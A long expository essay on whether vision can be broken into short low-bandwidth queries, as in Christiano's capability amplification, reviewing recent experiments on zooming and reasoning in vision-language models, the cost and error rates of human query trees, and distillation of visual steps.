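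Recent systems generate descriptions of visual categories from examples. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gave a model ten photographs from each class and asked it to describe the features that would distinguish the main object from similar ones. A language model then combined the ten descriptions into one for the whole class. For 200 species of bird, this would take 2,000 photographs and 200 summaries. This method is much simpler than Barnes's because it doesn't require showing that the summary helps anyone label the training photographs.

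The descriptions were also meant for models, which may not need what people need. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) studied what makes a good description for CLIP, an OpenAI model that judges how well a text matches a picture. It considered not only how many pictures CLIP classified correctly, but also how well the descriptions corresponded to visual features and to the data CLIP had learned from. A phrase that often appeared beside photographs of a certain warbler in CLIP's training data could help CLIP identify the warbler even if the phrase described nothing a person could see. In Barnes's scheme, such a phrase would earn nothing, because only human readers' labels count.

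## Does working in steps help today's AI models to see?

Unlike CLIP, vision-language models can answer questions about a picture in writing, and many of them can now break up an image themselves by zooming in on one part after another. Researchers can therefore test some of Christiano's idea by replacing the person with a model, although the model receives far more information at each step than a low-bandwidth overseer would.

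### Programs that ask about pictures

Two systems from 2023, VisProg and ViperGPT, resemble meta-execution in one respect. In both, a language model was given a question about a picture, but not the picture itself, and wrote a short program to answer the question. The program called ready-made tools, such as one that finds every object of a given kind. To work out how many muffins each child in a photograph could have if they shared fairly, ViperGPT wrote a program that found the muffins and the children, then divided the number of muffins by the number of children.

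The language model was in much the same position as the first agent in meta-execution, who has only the label PICTURE. But the tool that found the muffins was a trained network that took the whole photograph as input. These systems broke questions about pictures into steps, but did not break down the perception itself.

V*, a search method that Penghao Wu and Saining Xie published at the end of 2023, looked for objects too small to notice in a large photograph. If the model couldn't find an object, it used general knowledge to guess where the object would be, divided the picture, and searched the most likely pieces first. Wu and Xie also wrote a test of 191 questions about small details, which is also called V* and which researchers still use.

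### Asking for a closer look

In April 2025, OpenAI announced o3 and o4-mini, models that could crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while reasoning about it. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), this approach reached 95.7% accuracy on the V* questions. Research models with similar abilities followed. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) lists DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3 among those that learned to zoom through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many ways of answering, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Other models, such as Thyme and DeepEyesV2, can also write and run code.

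In *Learning Where to Look* (2026), the model asks for a closer look by giving the corners of a box, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction. A tool returns that part of the picture as a new image. The original is image 0, the first crop is image 1, and so on, and the model can crop any of them again by giving its number.

Working in steps could help with a question in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) that asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues tested models without tools, and several got the question wrong when they had to answer from the original picture. As an illustration, a model that could crop images might first request a box from (150, 200) to (850, 600) in image 0, which returns the sign without the street around it. It could then crop each of the five words from image 1, count to the third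 letter in each crop, and note the colour. In order, the colours would be green, yellow, white, blue and blue, which is the right answer.

OpenAI's *이미지를 이용한 생각* (2025), the Korean edition of the o3 announcement, summarizes the model's steps when a user asks what is written on a notebook in a photograph. The model enlarges the photograph and detects that the writing is upside down. It rotates the picture, crops the lower part, rotates the crop, and reads a note about finishing a roadmap on 4 February. This took 20 seconds.

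OpenAI warned that the models sometimes took unnecessary steps and could misread a picture even when the steps were sensible. A list of sensible steps is therefore weak evidence that the steps produced the answer. Researchers have to remove the steps to test whether the answer depends on them.

### Taking the zoom away

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two open models on about 15,000 picture questions with a tool for cropping and zooming. They tested the models throughout training, both with and without the tool, on six sets of questions about fine detail. They also repeated the training with no tool at all. The average accuracies were as follows:

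| Training | Tool available in the test? | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | No | 48.4% | 53.0% |
| Before this training | Yes | 42.2% | 61.2% |
| After training with the tool | No | 63.6% | 68.1% |
| After training without the tool | No | 64.4% | 67.8% |

Most of the improvement appeared even when the models could not zoom, and training without the tool improved them about as much. The models had become better at answering from a single look. Qwen3-VL, which had learned to zoom before the experiment, also depended less on the tool as training went on. By a measure that adds up the changes over all of training, the tool accounted for 30% of the change in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL.

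Ma and colleagues then examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong with the tool. In 271 of them, the model never cropped the image. The researchers checked 100 of these and judged that it should have cropped in 82. In the remaining 99 of the 370, the model did crop, but 52 of the crops showed the wrong place. Another 37 crops contained the answer and the model still got it wrong, and in the last ten the object was hard to make out even when enlarged. Choosing where to look was therefore a larger problem than interpreting the right crop.

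The crops may not matter much even when the model requests them. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on the same 65,000 examples of zooming. One version received the crops it requested. In both training and testing, the other instead received a line of text saying that the image had been skipped. When asked about the colour of a motorcycle helmet, both versions requested nearly the same region and correctly answered white.

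The table compares their accuracy with that of the original model answering directly. HR-Bench tests how well models perceive details in very large photographs. BLINK, from 2024, contains questions that people can answer almost at a glance, such as which of two marked points is nearer to the camera.

| Test | Original model, direct answer | Trained, receives crops | Trained, crops withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
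| V* | 80.6% | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| HR-Bench, 4K pictures | 71.3% | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| HR-Bench, 8K pictures | 68.6% | 64.4% | 67.5% |
| BLINK | 54.5% | 53.1% | 54.3% |
| Average of the six main tests (BLINK not included) | 73.9% | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a zoom is the text of the request, in which the model writes down where to look and what to look for. This is plausible, because the model still has the whole picture and the text could direct its attention to the right part. But on average neither version did better than the original model answering directly, so there is little gain for the text to explain. The comparison is stronger evidence that learning to zoom from examples did not help this model than that text can replace the zoomed-in image.

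Shao and colleagues also tested a more thoroughly trained model, DeepEyesV2 after reinforcement learning. It beat the original model's direct answers by 2.6 points on V* and by 4.8 and 2.1 points on the two HR-Bench tests. On BLINK, where people average about 96%, it scored 54.0%, slightly below the original model. A closer view evidently helps more with a small object than with judging which of two points is nearer.

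Training on zoomed pictures can also make a model worse at perceiving relations between objects. In the version that received crops, accuracy on V* questions about the relative position of two objects fell from 71% to 58%, even though its overall score with the tool rose. A crop around one object can leave out the other, which may be part of the reason.

### More pixels, or a better look at the same ones?

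Other comparisons report much larger gains from zooming. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) describes a system that learns which region to crop. It raised one model's average score on six tests from 52.3% to 64.3%, while three other ways of choosing a crop reached between 54% and 57%. But the model without zoom saw only one overview of each picture, so the comparison doesn't show whether it lacked detail or failed to use the detail it had.

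Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* A vision-language model turns a picture into a grid of visual tokens, each a list of numbers that describes a small square, and its language part works from those tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL, a token covers 28 by 28 pixels. Most models also shrink large pictures first to reduce computation. A zoom can therefore restore pixels lost in the shrinking, but it also spreads the same region over more tokens. A region three tokens wide and three high gets nine tokens before the zoom. Enlarging it 5.3 times in each direction gives it 256, even if the enlargement contains no new detail.

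The researchers collected questions that three models answered wrongly from the whole picture and correctly after a zoom into the right region. They then tried cheaper kinds of second look. This table covers the V* questions and a similar collection, in cases where the model had first seen at most half of the original pixels. The figures in brackets show how often the same operation worked on a random region:

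| Second look at the right region | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tokens from the first look | 4% (1%) | 9% (4%) | 8% (1%) |
| Blank out the rest of the picture | 23% (9%) | 38% (15%) | 32% (15%) |
| Crop the region without enlarging it | 20% (2%) | 27% (4%) | 21% (2%) |
| Enlarge the crop without adding detail | 67% (1%) | 65% (2%) | 74% (2%) |

In most of these failures, the model had already received the pixels it needed. In one example, a purple object was visible in the shrunken picture, but the model named the colour correctly only after the researchers enlarged the same pixels eight times in each direction. Objects usually had to be enlarged 6 to 12 times, while enlarging text more than about four times brought no further benefit.

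New pixels mattered more when the first image contained fewer of the original pixels. When the models had received one seventeenth of the original pixels, they needed new ones for 23% of the successful zooms on V* and 50% of those on questions about text. When they had received a quarter, the shares fell to 12% and 23%. These shares are upper limits, because the models also succeeded in some of these cases when the researchers enlarged the pixels they already had in other ways.

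Ge and colleagues supplied the right region every time, which helps explain why zooming looks so much better here than in the experiments by Ma and by Shao. With the region supplied, the models answered 91% to 95% of the V* questions correctly, however coarse the first picture was. Even when the first picture was at full resolution, zooming added 11 to 15 points for the two Qwen models. When the models had to find the region themselves in the coarsest pictures, their boxes covered the target for only 19% to 62% of questions. Zooming could therefore help these models a lot, but they often fail to find the right region. All three are small open models, and larger ones may be better at finding it.

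### Does longer reasoning help?

None of those second looks required the model to reason for longer. Kelly and colleagues at Google studied longer reasoning as part of *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that are easy for people, some with pictures and some only in words. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. The researchers tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But when those five had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and all four versions, their average fell to 85.8%.

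Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less on those questions than on questions about text and symbols. The 73% depends partly on how the researchers built the test, since they kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, so it doesn't apply to all mistakes that models make. The comparison of reasoning effort is more informative because it uses the same models on both kinds of question.

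Several other experiments support this. *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) found that the 8-billion-parameter InternVL-3.5 did worse on its perception tasks when it reasoned before answering than when it answered directly. The 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reported no clear link between the length of a model's reasoning and its accuracy on perception tests. This is weaker evidence because a model may reason for longer on harder questions, which would hide any benefit of reasoning.

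An experiment with medical images suggests how working in steps can do harm. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) gradually blurred the images and found that two models' accuracy fell sharply when they reasoned step by step, and more slowly when they answered directly. A model that first describes what it sees may base every later step on a wrong description. But the slower decline doesn't show that the models saw better when they answered directly. Their direct answers were fairly accurate even when the image was completely black, so they must have been guessing partly from the wording of the questions.

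Reasoning helps on some visual tests. The questions about videos in *PerceptionComp* (2026) require a model to keep track of who appears, when, and under what conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash became steadily more accurate on them as its reasoning limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens (pieces of text). On the visual puzzles of *VisRes Bench* (2025), every model improved when it could reason first, and the open models barely beat guessing when they couldn't. These tasks involve combining several observations. Longer reasoning seems to help a model use what it has seen, but it seems to help much less when the model has misread the picture.

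*Position* (2025) makes the related argument that reasoning is done without vision if it starts only after perception has ended. The paper proposes tests on things that are easy to check from pixels but hard to describe in words, such as characters on curved surfaces and figures hidden in patterns of coloured dots. If a description leaves out the difference that matters, reasoning about the description can't recover it. A tree of short questions has the same weakness when an agent's reply omits something, although an agent with a pointer can ask somebody to look again.

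### Looking again and still misreading

Looking again isn't always enough for a model either. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave models interactive puzzles like those that websites use to block bots. Models could see the results of their actions, yet 57.1% of their failures came from misreading the screen. The most common mistake was misjudging depth. On tasks where they had to adjust an object step by step while watching it, misreading caused 48 of 63 failures. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of its 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, and perception accounted for most of the difference.

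Today's models are much better at ordinary recognition. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) found that six leading models did well at recognizing objects, telling similar ones apart, counting and reading. GPT-6 Astra also reached human performance in reasoning about positions in flat pictures, which older models had difficulty with.

The remaining gap between people and models is largest where a person's eyes would move around the picture many times. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 problems that require a viewer to scan a picture, trace something through it, or carry a visual detail from one place to another. Three people averaged 96.1%. Six models were tested at their highest reasoning settings. GPT-5.5 did best, solving nine problems (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. GPT-5.5 solved two of the problems without seeing the pictures. Newer models may do better, but these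 results suggest that a long chain of reasoning should not be treated as equivalent to looking at a picture repeatedly.

### With people in place of the model

Every crop in these experiments goes to a trained visual encoder, which takes in the whole crop at once. A single Qwen2.5-VL token covers 784 pixels, about 130 times as many as the six greyscale pixels that Saunders calculated for a low-bandwidth overseer. Because the experiments divide images among viewers who can already recognize things, they provide little evidence about whether viewers who lack that ability could produce recognition together.

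Such viewers don't get the largest benefit of zooming. Enlarging pixels helps a model because its encoder represents small regions too coarsely. Somebody who sees six pixels doesn't have that problem and learns nothing from seeing them eight times as large. What overseers may see is limited by the number of possible patterns, which enlargement doesn't change.

Models also see the whole picture, at least roughly, before they choose where to zoom, whereas the first agent starts with only a label. Models still often choose badly, which suggests that the first agent would find the choice harder. An overview made of other people's replies might help, but it would contain only what those people thought to report.

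Reliability matters for people too. If a group answered the 341 queries from the example of the 7 and 98% of the replies were right, about seven would be wrong for each picture. Questions about four pixels are probably easier than those in *Humanity's First Exam*, but the group would still need a way to notice and fix mistakes.

o3 came closest to short queries when it solved a maze, another example in OpenAI's Korean announcement. The picture was 404 by 404 pixels. The model at first measured every pixel as black, because the walls were black and the passages transparent. After checking the numbers, it wrote a program that started at an opening in the top border and repeatedly tested whether neighbouring pixels were open, until it reached an opening at the bottom. The program returned a path of 1,144 pixels. Each test concerned a single pixel, so people could have done the same work without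 anyone seeing the maze. With four neighbours for each of the 163,216 pixels, they would have needed at most about 650,000 tests.

A group might therefore do well on some problems that vision-language models fail. One task in *An Exam for Active Observers* is to count the separate shapes in a clean drawing, and only two of the six models solved any of the five examples. The task requires little more than the same test of neighbouring pixels. Programmers already know a procedure for getting from single pixels to the answer for mazes and separate shapes, whereas the tools that found ViperGPT's muffins had to learn theirs from examples.

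## What would it cost to match a trained vision model?

A trained network is also a procedure, although nobody wrote it out. It names an object by multiplying and adding numbers, which people can do with pencil and paper. Breaking vision into short questions is therefore certain to work if each person receives three numbers, multiplies two of them, adds the third, and passes on the result. Wei Dai described the equivalent for translation. The only way he knew for a group to match the best translation software was for each member to act as a "human transistor", ignoring everything they knew about the meanings of words.

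### Copying a network by hand

ResNet-50, a standard vision network, needs 3.8 billion of these multiply-and-add steps for one photograph, according to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). *ResRep* (2020) gives 4.09 billion for the version in a widely used software library. At ten seconds a step, one person working without a break would need about 1,200 years to process one photograph by the lower count and 1,300 by the higher. A million people working in parallel might finish in about eleven hours, but the total work would be the same.

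Ten seconds is optimistic. A query with three numbers in it can have at most 10⁸ versions under Christiano's stricter limit, so each number can take only 464 values. Longer numbers would have to be split across several queries, as in long multiplication.

The group would also need the network's weights. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their networks on 1.28 million photographs, in batches of 256, for up to 600,000 steps, or about 154 million viewings. Working through that many viewings by hand for ResNet-50 would take about 185 billion years, even without calculating how to correct the weights after each batch. In practice the group would have to copy the weights from a computer. Its answers would then be the network's answers, including any mistakes, and would not depend on anyone's judgment about cats.

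This is why universality settles little, since the tree it guarantees may be no better than this one. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, set Christiano a test that excluded such trees. The agents start with only arithmetic, and each copy runs for at most a day, long enough to learn some algebra. Yudkowsky asked how they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks "without just operating a Turing machine that operates an AGI", meaning without mechanically running a program that does the thinking for them.

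Christiano didn't want people to copy a network either. He expected them to find a different, better method that a model could then learn. Dai asked why anyone should use people if they were only following an algorithm. Christiano answered that people can do more than hand-written code even when they see very little at a time. More importantly, he said, someone might know an algorithm that works but is exponentially slow, and amplification could turn it into one fast enough to compete.

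### An hour of work for a glance

The tree for recognizing a 7 is far cheaper than the copied network. Its 341 queries take 57 minutes at ten seconds each. The table compares it with other ways of handling a picture, using the same ten seconds throughout:

| Method | Queries | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| One person looks at the whole picture | 1 | 10 seconds |
| One pass over 32 by 32 pixels | 341 | 57 minutes |
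| One pass over 256 by 256 pixels | 21,845 | 61 hours |
| Every way of cutting up 32 by 32 pixels, with three readings of each piece | about 52 million | 16 years |
| ResNet-50 by hand, 224 by 224 pixels | 3.8 billion | 1,200 years |

People could label the 1.28 million photographs that He and colleagues used in less than two working years if they looked at each one for ten seconds. Even with the tree that needs the fewest queries, 341 per photograph, they would need about 580 working years at ten seconds per query, and the photographs would first have to be shrunk to thumbnails.

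The amount of searching matters more than the size of the picture. A single pass is enough for the 7 because the right question is obvious. A group looking for a cat might have to try many questions and many ways of dividing the picture, which would move the task to a lower row of the table.

### What happens when some answers are wrong

Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent. The chance that all 341 answers are right is 0.99³⁴¹, or about 3%. The group can improve on this by asking five people each question and taking the majority answer. If p is the chance that one person is wrong and there are only two possible answers, the majority is wrong with probability

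10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For p = 0.01 this is about one in 100,000. The chance that all 341 majority answers are right is then 99.7%, and the picture takes 4.7 hours instead of 57 minutes. Votes help less when individuals are less reliable:

| Each person is right | All 341 right, one person each | Three people each | Five people each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.2% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 66.8% | 97.4% |
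| 90% | almost never | almost never | 5.3% |

If people are right 90% of the time, getting above 99% accuracy takes 17 votes on every question, or about 16 hours per picture.

Voting can't correct mistakes that everyone makes. If a shadow looks exactly like an edge, five people will report an edge. If half of the 1% of wrong answers are of this kind, everyone gets the same one query in 200 wrong, and the chance of a perfect tree can't exceed 18%, however many people vote. The problem is worse for the scheme as Christiano described it, because his tree consists of copies of one person. Five copies of the same lookup table all make the same mistake, unless the table stores probabilities.

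Saunders suggested asking several versions of a query that approach the question differently. For pictures, the group could move the grid by one pixel and ask again, so that the deceptive shadow fell across different patches. Dai objected that this wouldn't help if all the overseers shared a wrong idea, such as a mistake that linguists as a whole accepted. Saunders agreed that variation alone couldn't fix a shared mistake like that, though he thought the group might recover if it later learned that its final answer was wrong.

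However, the final answer can be right even if some of the 341 answers are wrong. If somebody reports a bright pixel in an empty corner, the next agent up can treat it as a speck. Suppose every agent has a 1% chance of making a new mistake, and each wrong reply from below has a one in ten chance of making the agent who reads it answer wrongly. The final answer is then wrong only 1.6% of the time, even without voting. That rises to 4.8% if each wrong reply has a one in four chance of causing another error, and to about 25% if it has a one in two chance.

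One in four is the dividing line because each agent reads four replies. Below it, mistakes tend to disappear as answers move up the tree, and a deeper tree is hardly less reliable than a shallow one, but above it mistakes multiply. Extra votes are therefore most useful near the top, where no one is left to correct a mistake. Asking five people each of the 21 questions about regions of 8 by 8 pixels or larger adds only 14 minutes.

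### Why people need not answer every query

All these figures assume that people go through the whole tree for every picture. With distillation, people answer only a sample of queries during training, and a model learns to answer the rest. Christiano and colleagues further reduced the work people do by training a second model to imitate the overseer. This model learns which sub-questions the overseer asks and how they combine the replies, and then produces most of the training examples.

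If people spent ten seconds on each of a million queries, and the finished model then classified a billion photographs, the human work would average a hundredth of a second per photograph. The model could answer in a single step, so running it need not take more computation than running an ordinary network.

Christiano therefore set no limit on the size of the tree, which he expected to be enormous. He did require that learning all the subtasks not be much harder than learning the task itself. The model in training has to answer the sub-questions well enough to help the overseer. If it can't learn one kind of sub-question, training stalls on every question that depends on those answers, even though an ideal tree of people would eventually have solved it.

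### When the parts are harder to learn than the whole

Dai gave two examples where the condition seems to fail. The first was translation, which a network can learn from pairs of sentences. If people break translation down using linguistics, the model has to learn to apply linguistics, and no model at the time could do that well enough to reconstruct the ability to translate. The second was predicting a property of a molecule. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would ask for a simulation, which is probably much harder to learn than the one property, while an overseer who doesn't would have to ask the group to discover quantum mechanics.

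Christiano accepted that this was a general restriction. Without it, he said, the problem would be nearly trivial, because the people in the tree could do all the research needed to build a safe AI and then hand the decision to that AI. But he denied that the group had to use quantum mechanics. He thought that, as with translation, the group should use whatever rule an ordinary model uses, even an opaque one.

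Dai then asked why the group should look for such rules through short questions when overseers could train ordinary models on the measurements, examine them with whatever safety methods they had, and use them as tools in the next round. Christiano agreed that this might happen, but thought there were more natural ways to combine the two approaches. He also thought amplification would probably still have to reproduce or check most of the reasoning implicit in such a model.

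The linguistics example is weaker now that language models both translate and answer questions about grammar. The molecule example still works, because a model can learn a useful shortcut without being able to do the calculation that explains it.

Vision has a close equivalent. A full explanation of why a patch of a cat's fur looks grey would involve the cat's shape, the colour of its coat, and the direction of the light. A group that insisted on such explanations would have to work out the whole scene in three dimensions, while a network can learn to name the cat without doing so. The image grammars and lists of parts that researchers wrote by hand are the counterpart of linguistics.

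Some visual subtasks are certainly easy to learn. A question about four grey pixels has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a model could memorize every answer. It's less clear whether the questions in the middle of the tree are easy to learn, such as whether two pieces of contour belong to the same outline or which of two regions is in front. Recent models name objects very well, yet most of the leading models in one test couldn't count the separate shapes in a clean drawing. The intermediate questions people would ask to identify a cat may therefore be harder for a model than identifying the cat directly. Training on those questions might close the gap, since few models have been trained much on them.

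The overseers could also follow Dai's alternative and train a network to find ears, then consult it like any other agent. This would solve the learning problem, but the group would then depend on an ordinary vision model for the perception it was supposed to supply, and would need another way to check that model.

### What the 2018 experiment measured

The five toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 are a test of the learning condition, because their sub-questions were known to lead to the answer. The last column shows how often the researchers had to call the program that stood in for the overseer:

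| Problem | How the overseer breaks it down | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Find the value of one of 64 variables defined in terms of each other | Look up its definition, then ask for the values in it | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all six-digit binary numbers that fit a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
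| Find the label that a group of connected points shares | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, then ask for the remaining distance | 24,000 |

People would have needed about 190 hours to answer these 67,000 calls at ten seconds each. At the same speed, they would need about 13 working years to supply even ten million of the correct answers that direct training needed, if they could work them out that quickly.

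OpenAI said it aimed to match ordinary training with less information, not to surpass it, and the results came close. The extra computation came from producing the training examples. Each example took three to ten calls to the model and to the imitation of the overseer, but the researchers used each one about ten times, so producing the examples took only about as much computation as training on them.

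Each higher-level question depends on several answers from the level below, so mistakes accumulated and accuracy fell slightly with each level. The researchers dealt with this partly by letting the overseer return a question mark when the replies were inconsistent. They also began with small problems and made them larger only when the model reached 85% accuracy, though direct training needed this gradual increase too.

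The network problem is the most similar to visual search. To find the first step of a path, the overseer asks the model for its current best guess, then gets an alternative by either asking again or choosing a neighbouring point at random. If both are possible steps, the overseer asks for the distance from each to the destination and returns the closer one. Answering the question requires asking it again, so people could never finish the tree of questions by hand. The method works because the model's guesses improve a little in each round. A group could look for a cat's ear in the same way, by comparing the model's best candidate with a random alternative, if short questions were enough to tell which looked more like an ear.

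Christiano and colleagues list other simplifications besides the hand-written overseer and the exact answers. Their model learned by copying answers, although they expected to train it with rewards for many real tasks. They also started with a set of practice questions that covered every sub-question that would come up. For photographs, somebody would have to put together such a set, including all the odd questions about edges and shadows that might arise.

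They expected that learning to break tasks down would still take less training than learning to do whole tasks, because breaking a task down is strictly easier than doing it without help. That is true for an overseer who sees everything, who can always ignore the assistants and answer directly, but an overseer who sees only six pixels of a cat doesn't have that option. Most people also find naming a cat much easier than breaking the task down, so the reduction in training on the toy problems is a poor guide to the reduction on photographs.

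### Distilling visual steps into one look

Later work used distillation to make step-by-step methods cheaper, mostly without mentioning amplification. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes a method in which people repeatedly improve how a language model breaks down questions about scientific papers. The paper lists distillation among the future work needed to make such breakdowns competitive in cost with answering directly.

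*Visual Program Distillation* (Hu, Stretcu and colleagues, 2023) was an early test on images. A language model wrote as many as five programs for each question about a picture, in the style of ViperGPT. The researchers ran the programs, kept one that gave the right answer, and rewrote its steps as ordinary sentences. They then trained a vision-language model, PaLI-X, to give both the answer and the steps. The programs also called PaLI-X as one of their tools, so in effect the model learned from what it could do with help from copies of itself, much as in one round of amplification.

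The trained model was much more accurate than the programs it had learned from. But it beat a model trained the same way without the steps by only 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points on nine of ten measures, and scored 0.1 points lower on the other. The researchers also used known answers to select the programs, which amplification couldn't do. This selection mattered a great deal on tasks such as counting and multi-step questions, where sampling five programs instead of one made it 10 to 45 points more likely that at least one was right.

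Hu and colleagues tried one task, recognizing hateful memes, without any known answers. The program described the picture, read the text in it, and asked a language model whether the meme was hateful. It was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 61.4% for PaLI-X after the general training. Training PaLI-X on the program's unfiltered steps gave the best result until then for a method without labels. Working without known answers is closer to what amplification requires, although much of the evidence in a meme is text.

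Wei, He and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Zooming without Zooming*. They cut small regions containing objects out of photographs, usually less than a tenth of the picture. Large models that saw only the crop wrote questions about it and answered them, and the researchers kept the questions on which the answers largely agreed. They then put each question back with the full photograph, drew a box around the region, and trained smaller models to give the same answer. In the tests there was no box, and the models had to answer from a single look at the whole picture. The table shows average accuracy on four tests of fine detail:

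| Model | Single look, before this training | Zooming in as it answers | Single look, after this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 73.7% | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 76.5% | 79.1% | 81.9% |

The trained models were also about ten times as fast as those that zoomed. They needed 74,000 training questions and no human labels. This is good evidence that answers about pieces of a picture can teach a model to see the whole picture better, and that the model can then skip the separate steps.

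It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the pieces. In a smaller comparison with 10,000 questions, Wei and colleagues had the large models write some questions from the full photograph instead of a crop. Training on those questions gave an average of 66.9% on six tests, compared with 68.0% for questions from crops without the box and 70.9% with it. Showing the model where to look during training contributed more than the better answers did. In a tree of queries, pointers could supply the same information, since they record which region each answer is about.

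On the researchers' own test, the larger model improved from 37.9% to 58.1% with the full picture, still short of the 73.4% it scored when given the right crop. This gain probably overstates the model's improvement, because the researchers produced the test questions by much the same method as the training questions. On the other ten tests they used, the average score rose by about four points.

Wei and colleagues argue that training can replace any step whose result a model could predict from the picture it already has, such as zooming, rotating or drawing a line. A web search is different because it brings in new information. By this standard, training should be able to replace every query about the pixels of a photograph, as long as the model receives the photograph at full resolution. It could not replace asking a friend which of two lookalikes the photograph shows, because the friend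 would be adding information that isn't in the picture.

Two other papers take the same approach. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) replaces each zoom with a sentence that names a region and describes an imagined closer look at it. *SelfThinker* (2026) trains models on visual puzzles with helper images. On 1,092 visual-search puzzles, the trained model was right 99.0% of the time with the helper image and 98.9% without it. The helper image contained nearly the whole solution, since it alone was enough for 96.5% of the puzzles, but the model had learned to work without it.

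None of these image experiments tests the hard part of Christiano's scheme. The large models that answered questions about crops could already recognize what was in them, and Wei and colleagues distilled only one level of decomposition. They also left out most questions about spatial relations and about several objects at once, which would require a tree to combine what different agents saw. In amplification, the first round would start with people who see a few pixels each, and the newly trained model would then become the assistant for a harder round of questions. No published experiment seems to have done this with photographs.
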